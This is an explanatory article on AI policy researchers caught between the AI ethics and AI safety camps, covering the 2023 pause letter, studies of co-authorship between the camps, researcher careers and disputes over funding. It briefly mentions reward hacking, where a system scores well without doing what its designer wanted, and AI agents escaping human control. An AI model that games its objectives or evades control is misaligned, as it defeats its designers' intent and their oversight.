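# AI policy researchers between AI ethics and AI safety

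## Who works on AI policy between the ethics and safety camps?

AI policy researchers study and draft rules for artificial intelligence (AI). They advise legislatures, ministries and companies on which systems need testing, who may inspect them, who is liable when they cause harm, and who may buy the chips that run them. They work at universities, think tanks, charities and government institutes, and their training ranges from sociology to chemical engineering. Researchers and journalists commonly divide people who worry about AI into an ethics camp and a safety camp. They place many policy researchers in one or the other with little regard to job title, sometimes because of an employer, a funder or a signature on an open letter.

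### The two camps and their disputed names

The AI ethics camp consists of researchers and advocates who study the harms of AI systems in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid data labelling. They ask who gets hurt, and whom people can hold responsible when software refuses them a loan. Their evidence is mostly about things that have already happened, and includes tests of products on the market, interviews with affected people and records of accidents. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the camp to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both date from 2018.

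The AI safety camp studies severe risks from advanced AI, chiefly catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. Roytburg and Miller begin its history with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human life. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, brought such worries closer to ordinary engineering by setting out five technical problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designer wanted. The camp's evidence is largely arguments about what future systems could do and experiments on present ones. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, has heavily influenced the camp. The safety camp's institutions are harder to list than those of the ethics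 camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and had to collect many safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

The camps also explain failure differently. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers look to the institutions around the system and the inequalities it reproduces. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) suggest that much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how likely AI agents beyond human control are. People who consider such agents a real prospect will accept strong measures and some neglect of other problems, while those who consider them close to impossible will see the same measures as wasteful, or as helping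 AI companies by making their products sound powerful.

Neither camp's name is neutral. Bristow and colleagues point out that concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, so "ethics" cannot belong to one side. "Safety" cannot either, since a biased policing tool is a safety matter for anyone the police wrongly stop. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human values or intentions, sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of one of the other two. In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", a phrase everyone supports but each speaker defines differently.

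### The pause letter

The best-known open conflict between the camps began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed.

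*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper from the ethics camp on the harms of ever larger language models, was the first work in the letter's references. Its writers included Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who all criticised the letter. Mitchell, who had earlier overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

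Mitchell also complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, though this attracted less notice. Anyone drafting a law would have raised the same point, because a legal duty can't bind anyone if the level of power at which it begins is undefined. Legislators have since tried to define that level with compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply.

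The rest of the letter lists policies, many of which would have been familiar to the people who objected. It calls for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, marks that distinguish synthetic images from real ones, and "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem". Deborah Raji, a computer scientist whose work on audits comes out of the ethics camp, had proposed in a 2021 keynote that independent auditors get access to AI systems. The letter also calls for tracking large pools of computing power and for public funding of technical safety research, which are more typical of the safety camp. So the two sides disagreed mainly about which dangers justified the policies and which dangers should come first. Roytburg and Miller go further and cite broad support for the moratorium as a sign of common ground. That overstates the agreement, given how three of the most prominent ethics researchers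 responded, but there was common ground on several of the measures.

### More than two positions

In the week after the letter, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) already described more than two camps, with different and sometimes competing aims, and noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. Schneier counts three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. Two of them are the people who fear far-off catastrophe and those alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes. Bristow and colleagues add accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, along with open-source programmers, computer-security professionals, libertarians and people from the poorer countries where most of the world lives. They also observe that both sides of the argument about uncontrollable AI include people on the political left and right.

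*A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen's primer for journalists new to the subject, opens with puzzles such as how Steve Bannon, a right-wing populist, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, came to support the same side of an AI bill. People who describe these groups are usually involved in the field themselves, and Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is a major player in AI policy.

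The ethics and safety labels leave out geopolitics. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) contrasts a story in which humanity must slow AI down together with one in which the United States must outrun China, and finds that many influential people want to believe both. It argues that the two stories came into conflict in the summer of 2026. A policy researcher in Washington may spend more time on that conflict than on any of the disputes over the pause letter.

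The older labels persist anyway. Bristow and colleagues found that the supposed conflict between the two camps still affects how much people who work on AI governance trust one another. That trust matters because their work depends on joint reports and invitations to closed meetings.

### Four kinds of policy work

Audit and accountability researchers work out how outsiders can examine an AI system and who is responsible for the problems they find. A third-party audit is a structured examination of a system or its developer by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. In 2019 Raji and Joy Buolamwini studied what happened after auditors publicly named companies whose commercial AI products gave biased results. Auditing now also includes frontier AI auditing. As Brundage defines it in *The Launch of AVERI*, outsiders rigorously check whether what developers say about safety and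 security is true, and measure the developers' systems and conduct against the standards that apply to them.

Researchers on compute and frontier regulation study which models and companies a law should cover and what it should require of those companies. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though some researchers dislike the term. Compute governance is policy on the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. It appeals partly because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track software, which can be copied in seconds.

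National-security analysts study military uses of AI, technology theft and rival states' plans. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) does this with data scientists, regional specialists and policy specialists. For one brief, its staff examined procurement records from April to November 2020 to see what AI the US Defense Department and China's People's Liberation Army were buying.

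Some researchers work inside government institutes that test advanced models. Britain's opened as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Canada and the United States also set up their own. Staff write evaluation protocols, which specify the tasks a model receives, the tools it may use and how an examiner scores the result. Outsiders, such as university researchers, can also advise these institutes without joining the civil service.

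The four kinds of work overlap. An auditor needs a legal definition of which models to audit, and a security analyst who recommends monitoring for misuse has to know what a company can observe about its users.

### What they produce

A conference paper has to persuade reviewers that its result is new and sound. Most policy documents are for a decision-maker who has set the question and will decide by a certain date, even without an answer. For example, when a US agency plans guidance, it may publish a list of questions and invite comments. Researchers reply, often in a few weeks, and later check whether the agency's final report includes their points.

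Raji's curriculum vitae illustrates the mixture of research and policy work. From 2022 to 2025 she led a small team on audit tools at the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The team published two peer-reviewed papers, one of which won a best-paper award, and did policy work that a count of conference papers would miss. It submitted three policy comments, and the US telecommunications agency NTIA and the European Commission each cited one in a report. Team members also presented to the US Federal Trade Commission, the British media regulator Ofcom and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

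On 22 April 2026, Helen Toner of CSET testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee at a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. Her written statement covered distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, and recommended that companies share intelligence about threats and get help monitoring misuse of their models (CSET, 2026). The fear of losing control of AI, the central concern of the safety camp, came up when Senator Josh Hawley questioned her. She replied that American leadership would be worth little "if that's at the expense of AI overrunning the entire planet".

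Researchers also regularly produce smaller items around such occasions. CSET's page *Helen Toner* lists explainers on how language models work, opinion pieces, a podcast on the geopolitics of advanced AI, and comments to reporters on military contracts, visas for Chinese students and AI in human resources. Researchers write bill text less often, and it requires more precision because a loose phrase can exempt a company or cover a hobbyist. Commissioned reports fall between briefings and bills. One example is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested and Raji helped write.

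This output is a problem for studies that measure the divide by counting papers, such as those by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh and by Roytburg and Miller. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) allowed for it by treating governance as a separate area and including practitioners who may not publish at all. They surveyed 93 researchers on AI safety and ethics, 25 of whom gave governance as their main field. In interviews, some of those 25 complained about the available evidence; a policy manager at a nonprofit said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

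### Four careers

Raji studied engineering in Toronto and entered the field through a mentorship with Google's Ethical AI team. She then held posts at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. From 2021 to 2025 she sat on the steering committee of FAccT. That record puts her in the ethics camp, but she was also a delegate to the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and advises Canada's AI safety institute. She said in early 2026 that she was a fellow at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American rights groups, and was completing a doctorate at Berkeley.

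Toner came from the other direction. After earning a degree in chemical engineering, she advised policymakers and grantmakers at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of an Oxford governance centre. She joined CSET and served on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Much of her published work is about China and national security, but she also helped write a CSET series that explains AI safety research to officials, and an article on the divisions among people who worry about AI.

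Miles Brundage worked at the US Department of Energy's research agency ARPA-E and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former centre, before leading policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of frontier developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that more than 30 safety researchers and governance experts wrote the accompanying paper with him. He also sits on a scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act, according to *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile by the Washington security think tank CNAS.

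Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, was acting head of the White House science office for much of 2022. That October the office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Its first principle is safe and effective systems, and its second is protection against algorithmic discrimination. Nelson then returned to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where her lab hosts the AI Policy and Governance Working Group. Raji belongs to the group, and *Miles Brundage*, a profile from the think tank IFP, lists Brundage as a member too.

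### Topics, colleagues and beliefs

The term "straddlers" doesn't specify what these four people straddle. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish efforts to connect the camps' research problems, communities and worldviews. Similarly, an individual can straddle the camps in the topics they study, the people they work with or the beliefs they hold, without doing so in all three.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, took up the safety camp's questions and gave an ethics-camp answer. They compared three of the problems from the 2016 safety agenda with real failures. One case was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The operator had been looking at a phone, which seemed to fit the safety literature's term "absent supervision", but federal investigators found that Uber's managers could review what their operators were doing and seldom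 did, and blamed an inadequate safety culture. Another case was a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from guidelines and published studies, and it failed to adapt when a new drug changed how doctors treated some tumours. Raji and Dobbe concluded that the safety vocabulary described part of each failure but left out managers, users and the distribution of power. Both gave AI Now as their affiliation, and Raji's fellowship there ended in 2020, so the work appears to predate the pause letter by several years.

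Their later choices show that researchers can work on the same topic without working together. Raji became one of the many contributors to the *International AI Safety Report*, while Dobbe criticized the report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Contributing to the report does not commit researchers to a shared outlook, and neither does joining Nelson's working group, which Bristow and colleagues cite as an example of collaboration across the divide. Such collaboration is still uncommon in academic publishing, where Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one camp.

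Beliefs are the hardest to observe, because biographies list employers and committees but almost never the probability a person assigns to a loss of control over AI. Toner's answer to Hawley is unusual in revealing something of the kind. The survey by Bo and colleagues gives limited evidence about a larger group. Of its 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one research area, but the areas (technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative) are kinds of work, and someone can combine two of them without leaving a camp. The questions about four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction, are more informative. Governance researchers rated the risks as more imminent than technical or sociotechnical researchers did. The sample was small and drawn mostly from a conference that exists to bring the two camps together, but if the result holds more widely, policy researchers may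 expect trouble sooner than either camp does, rather than simply holding a diluted version of each camp's worries.

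## How separate are the two research communities?

Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom in AI ethics and AI safety, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what each camp's researchers write about the other in their papers. Both pairs found that the camps have little to do with each other, but both relied on academic papers, which leave out most policy work.

### Who writes papers with whom

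Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers that appeared at twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the venues cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML (a meeting on secure and trustworthy machine learning). They kept any paper that matched at least one of their 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the ethics list wrongly picked out 56% of the papers it should have ignored, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, read the remaining titles and abstracts and discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions by hand, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

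A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by all its keyword matches. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. The collection had 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. An author's score combines the scores of their papers. Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, then linked any two of the remaining 4,564 people who had written a paper together.

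They then calculated homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people from the same camp. It was 83.1%, or about five in six. If people in two camps of similar size picked co-authors at random, it would be about half. The figure was 73.5% for the safety camp alone and 68.2% for the ethics camp. Both are lower than the overall figure because a link between the camps counts against each camp but only once overall.

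These three figures are consistent only if the calculation has just two groups, but 51% of the people in the network are mixed, meaning their work touches both keyword lists. Roytburg and Miller must have either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. An author needs only one paper on "explainability" (a safety keyword) and another on "transparency" (an ethics keyword) to count as mixed. Still, the best-known number about the divide is of little use for understanding this majority.

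### The people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared in 88.1% of those chains, and the top 1% appeared in 58.0%. In the abstract, including the version published in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller attribute over 85% of the bridging links to 5% of *papers*, but their results concern authors.

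The divide between safety and ethics explains little of this concentration. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels across the same network, the top 5% of researchers were still on 86.4% of the chains. Academic co-authorship generally depends on a few prolific people who have written with many others.

To test what would happen if those people left, Roytburg and Miller deleted the best-connected authors in batches and recalculated everything. Homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8% with 100 authors gone, and to 90.7% with 400 gone. After 200 deletions, the share of chains that ran through the top 5% of authors fell to 50.8%. It fell further in their random comparisons, to 47.5% with shuffled labels and to 18.3% in a network with randomly rearranged links. Yet Roytburg and Miller say that the drop in the real network far outpaces the drop in the random comparisons,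 and they take it as a sign of extreme fragility. The rise in homophily is better evidence that the camps would drift further apart without their best-connected members.

The separation is less clear when measured by distance in the co-author network. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were unrelated to co-authorship. But only 15.0% of pairs within the ethics camp were connected at that distance, compared with 23.6% within the safety camp. By this measure, a typical ethics researcher is slightly closer to safety researchers than to other ethics researchers. At seven steps, the difference between cross-camp and within-camp pairs was no longer statistically significant.

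### What papers say about the other camp

Co-authorship can't show whether people read each other's work or what they think of it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the contents of papers instead. The latest version of their study, from October 2026, covers 3,555 papers, about half from FAccT and AIES and half from the safety literature. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales.

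The engagement scale measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields. A 1 means that the paper never mentions the other field as a field, and a 4 means that the relationship is its central topic. Borrowing a method doesn't count. An ethics paper about training models on human feedback scores 1 unless it discusses what safety researchers think. The integration scale measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns into one frame. A paper that treats the other side only as an opponent scores 1, and one that builds a joint method or governance proposal scores 4. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose an even number of levels so that the model couldn't settle on a middle value when unsure. They treated scores below 3 as low, which gives four modes of engagement:

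| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 3,400 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but the scoring can't detect a refusal. A paper on noisy training data that has no reason to mention bias in hiring is counted the same way as one whose writers avoid the subject on purpose. The figure therefore shows how rarely papers discuss the divide, not how many researchers reject the other side.

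The counts in the smaller rows depend on how well the model classified papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 random ones it had labelled disengaged. They compared the scores using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was fairly low, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasoning wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found it convincing. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but their judgments were no longer independent of the model's, so the earlier figures are a better guide to its reliability. The sample of disengaged papers was also small. If 2% of the papers labelled disengaged were misclassified, that would be nearly 70 papers, more than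 all the bridging papers combined, and a sample of 100 could easily miss the problem.

The differences between the fields are statistically significant but involve few papers. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics side and six from the safety side. One ethics paper called worries about losing control of AI "an extremely premature set of concerns". One safety paper rejected building moral reasoning into machines, arguing that machines need to be stable and safe instead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note, much as Bristow and colleagues did, that this dispute is often more about how capable AI can become than about moral values.

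Researchers who criticize the other community in print can still work with it later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples of confrontation include a 2022 paper in which Raji and colleagues argued that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than deployed systems often do. Raji later worked on the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Governance and transparency

Researchers in the two fields work on some of the same problems, even when they don't discuss each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks they address and found seven kinds that both fields study, including weak governance of AI and several forms of opacity. Both fields have papers on conflicts between jurisdictions, missing standards and poor coordination between countries.

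The two communities mean different things by governance. Ethics papers mostly treat it as a way to establish who is liable for harm and hold them to account. Safety papers focus more on keeping systems technically robust and reliable from design to use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, raise questions of responsibility for ethics researchers and of misuse for safety researchers.

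The two groups also want different things from transparency. Ethics researchers ask whether a person turned down by an automated system can get an explanation they can act on. They also want to know where training data came from, partly because it may include copyrighted or abusive material. Safety researchers more often want to see inside the model so they can monitor and control what it does, and they study training data to learn what a model has memorised or how well it will handle new situations. A law that required "transparency" without defining it could satisfy one group and give the other almost nothing it wanted.

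Papers that engage with the other camp tend to be about which values a system should serve and how society should govern it. None of the 59 bridging papers covered defending models against adversarial attacks, a subject of about 20% of the disengaged papers. Public oversight came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side but in only one of the 21 from the ethics side. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discussed it, so ethics researchers seem to raise oversight more often when criticising the safety camp than when looking for common ground with it. An AI model also did this last round of coding, and no human independently checked it.

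Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared titles and abstracts from each year and found that the two literatures have grown more similar, mainly because safety papers became more like the typical ethics paper. They caution that AI writing tools could be making all researchers' prose more uniform.

### Where policy researchers fall in the data

Neither sample was built to find policy researchers. Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings and then removed everyone with a single paper, so an analyst who wrote ten think-tank reports and one FAccT paper would not appear in their network. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included policy organisations only in their safety sample, which has work from RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Britain's AISI. A report from the AI Now Institute could enter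 the ethics sample only if it was published as a paper at FAccT or AIES. Since papers that engage with the other camp tend to be about values and governance, this imbalance may explain some of the safety side's higher rate of bridging.

The two studies also put governance in different camps. Roytburg and Miller's ethics keywords include "AI governance", "AI regulation" and "algorithmic audit", and their instructions to the language model also put governance under ethics. A paper on licensing frontier developers, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, could therefore count as ethics in one study and safety in the other, so it is risky to apply either study's figures to a policy researcher.

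The survey by Bo and colleagues did include policy researchers. In it, technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration across disciplines than governance or sociotechnical researchers did. This is some evidence that policy researchers are less isolated than the bibliometric figures imply, but the sample was small, and researchers can work across disciplines without working across the ethics and safety camps.

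### What a better study would count

A study of policy researchers would need to begin with policy documents. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) took this approach to the political left and right in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*. They assembled about 2 million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021 and counted how often think tanks cited one another. Citations between think tanks of the same ideology were about five times as common as citations between those of different ideologies. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited one another a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. Documents that cited scientific research were less segregated by ideology.

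A researcher could repeat the analysis with ethics and safety in place of left and right, but would first have to label the organisations. Kim and colleagues did this by combining existing ideology scores, membership of a network of state-level think tanks and the wording of mission statements. The AI camps have no membership list, and using funders as a substitute would assume that money determines which camp someone belongs to.

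Citations would also miss most of the material. Kim and colleagues used a database called Overton, which Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined in detail in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*. Of the think-tank documents in Overton, 31.0% cite any scholarly work that the database can detect, and 38.0% cite another policy document. Short briefings and replies to government consultations often cite nothing, so the study would also have to record who signed them together.

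In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and sorted their 21 witnesses by affiliation. Most represented the technology industry, though Toner and Margaret Mitchell both testified. Committees choose their witnesses, so the list shows more about what senators wanted to hear than about who works with whom.

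Shared membership of advisory groups and joint work on commissioned reports would be better signs of cooperation, if the study gave less weight to very large projects. A report with 100 contributors produces 4,950 pairs of collaborators, many of whom may never have spoken to each other. Work on legislative drafting would be the hardest to trace, because a bill lists its sponsors but seldom the researchers who suggested its definitions. Identifying those researchers would require interviews with legislative staff and, ideally, earlier drafts with their comments.

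## How does funding get a policy researcher labelled?

Few policy researchers can be placed in a camp by counting papers, so journalists and politicians usually judge them by their funding. They start from a donor with a known interest, find the organisations the donor supports, and attribute the interest to the people who work there. American critics have made this accusation in three waves since 2023. Their account of what the money was buying changed between waves, though the donors and institutions stayed much the same.

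### The Horizon fellows

On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*, by Brendan Bordelon. Much of the article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people in technology policy and places them temporarily in government offices and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary in Fortune, more than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding their salaries. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

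The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, later added figures in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, and millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy technology donors. Nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones. Others went to the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, RAND (a large research institution that advises governments) and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

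The organisations also shared people. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programs had both worked at CSET, the Georgetown think tank where Helen Toner works. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and now runs RAND, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023, he told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI.

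In 2023 the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold Politico's story as one about "left-wing" money paying for fellows who worked to shift policy towards existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. The main worry that year was distraction, which gave people in the ethics camp a nonpartisan reason to object. Congressional offices have few staff, and work on extinction leaves them less time for problems such as biased hiring software. Margaret Mitchell had made much the same complaint about the pause letter that spring.

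Deborah Raji argued that Open Philanthropy wanted a licensing regime, under which developers would need permission to build or release advanced models, and that only some companies could cope with one. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said, in a passage that The New American, a conservative magazine, reproduced from Politico's reporting. According to the magazine, she also thought the foundation favoured licensing because firms in its own network would benefit. Her claim about competition does not depend on her claim about motive. A licence that costs millions to obtain would shut out small companies even if everyone who proposed it sincerely feared a catastrophe.

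Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that the foundation had no say in how it screened, trained or placed fellows. He added that Horizon's founders began the fellowship as consultants to the foundation and remained so until they could set up a legal entity and pay the salaries themselves. That explains why the foundation's name was on the early payments, but it also confirms that the foundation was involved in starting the programme.

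In its defence, Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets hosts direct the fellows' work. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. But Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considered it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had a stake, whatever they believed.

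Influence on a specific policy has been hard to prove. The Examiner's best example is the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the bill, and many effective altruists support export controls on such chips. The newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, and Banks's office did not answer.

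### Who pays a borrowed official

Much of the argument is about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and certain other organisations. The agency and the home organisation sign a written agreement, and the borrowed person works at the agency for a limited period. The home organisation typically keeps paying their salary and benefits, which the government may reimburse. The Examiner says the Act also covers fellows in congressional offices, but Senator Ted Cruz, the Act's best-known critic in this dispute, describes it only as a route into agencies.

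The law lets the government get scarce expertise cheaply. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel office, so a donor's fellows can be difficult for outsiders to find. The arrangement is common. The National Science Foundation alone asked for money in its 2025 budget request to help support 1,630 such positions.

### Senator Cruz's letters

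Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the departments of Commerce and Transportation in the summer of 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and by April 2024 the White House was reporting that they had met all the early deadlines with only 150 new AI staff. Cruz suspected that outsiders had done the work, and asked for the name, title, office and AI duties of each borrowed staff member.

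In his letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he cited Bordelon's article for the general concern that fellows were serving their organisations' funders. He cited the New York Post for the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department.

Cruz also named a second donor, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Politico had earlier reported that Schmidt's money helped place associates in the White House science office. That office was working on algorithmic discrimination, a central concern of the ethics camp, and later in 2022 it published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* under Alondra Nelson. Cruz called algorithmic discrimination "an alarmist phrase" that bureaucrats used to justify policing, and potentially censoring, AI algorithms. Critics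 from the ethics camp had feared that donors like Moskovitz would crowd out work on discrimination, but Cruz saw that work as part of the same scheme.

Cruz kept the argument about competition, however. He said large AI companies were using the borrowed staff to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda", which is close to what Raji had said about licensing. Raji wants outsiders to have more power to inspect AI companies, and Cruz was attacking an executive order that made companies report to the government, but both could point out that a rich donor was paying people who wrote rules.

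The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the inquiry, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, went further than the letter's evidence. Moskovitz and Schmidt both made their fortunes at technology companies, but Cruz gave no example of a company paying a borrowed official. He did point out that Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the new US institute, had worked at OpenAI, which is a reasonable concern but a separate one from who pays an official's salary.

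Later that year, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz complained that the administration was coordinating AI policy with Britain and the European Union without instructions from Congress. A legal summary on Mondaq identifies his target as the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. Cruz asked the Justice Department for its records on whether the institute should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers political work in the United States for foreign interests.

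### Matheny, Buchanan and Anthropic

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used documents from a freedom-of-information request to support the accusation and linked it to Anthropic. It traced how Matheny, then a senior White House official, had used the personnel act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding at the time. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan entered government.

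According to the documents, Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. The public, not Moskovitz, therefore paid for that work. Anyone who objects to Buchanan's appointment over funding has to rely on his earlier job at a think tank that Moskovitz's foundation supported.

The evidence that Buchanan served Anthropic is even weaker. He helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep such controls, but his White House work was over by then. The letter shows that Anthropic liked the policy, which also had many supporters whose main concern was the Chinese military. The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET did not mean that donors had dictated anyone's opinions, and that donors often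 choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no law or ethics rule, and that in government he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The article also reported that in 2025 Moskovitz had moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He could no longer profit from the shares himself, but the charity, which funds AI research, would have more to give away whenever Anthropic's value rose. Within months, critics were making this their main argument.

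### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about the dangers of AI. His posts had more than 173 million views by late that month. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had given up his equity to leave, and quoted him as saying that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace their development and to give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. He gave METR as an example of an evaluator. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents to see whether developers could lose control of them.

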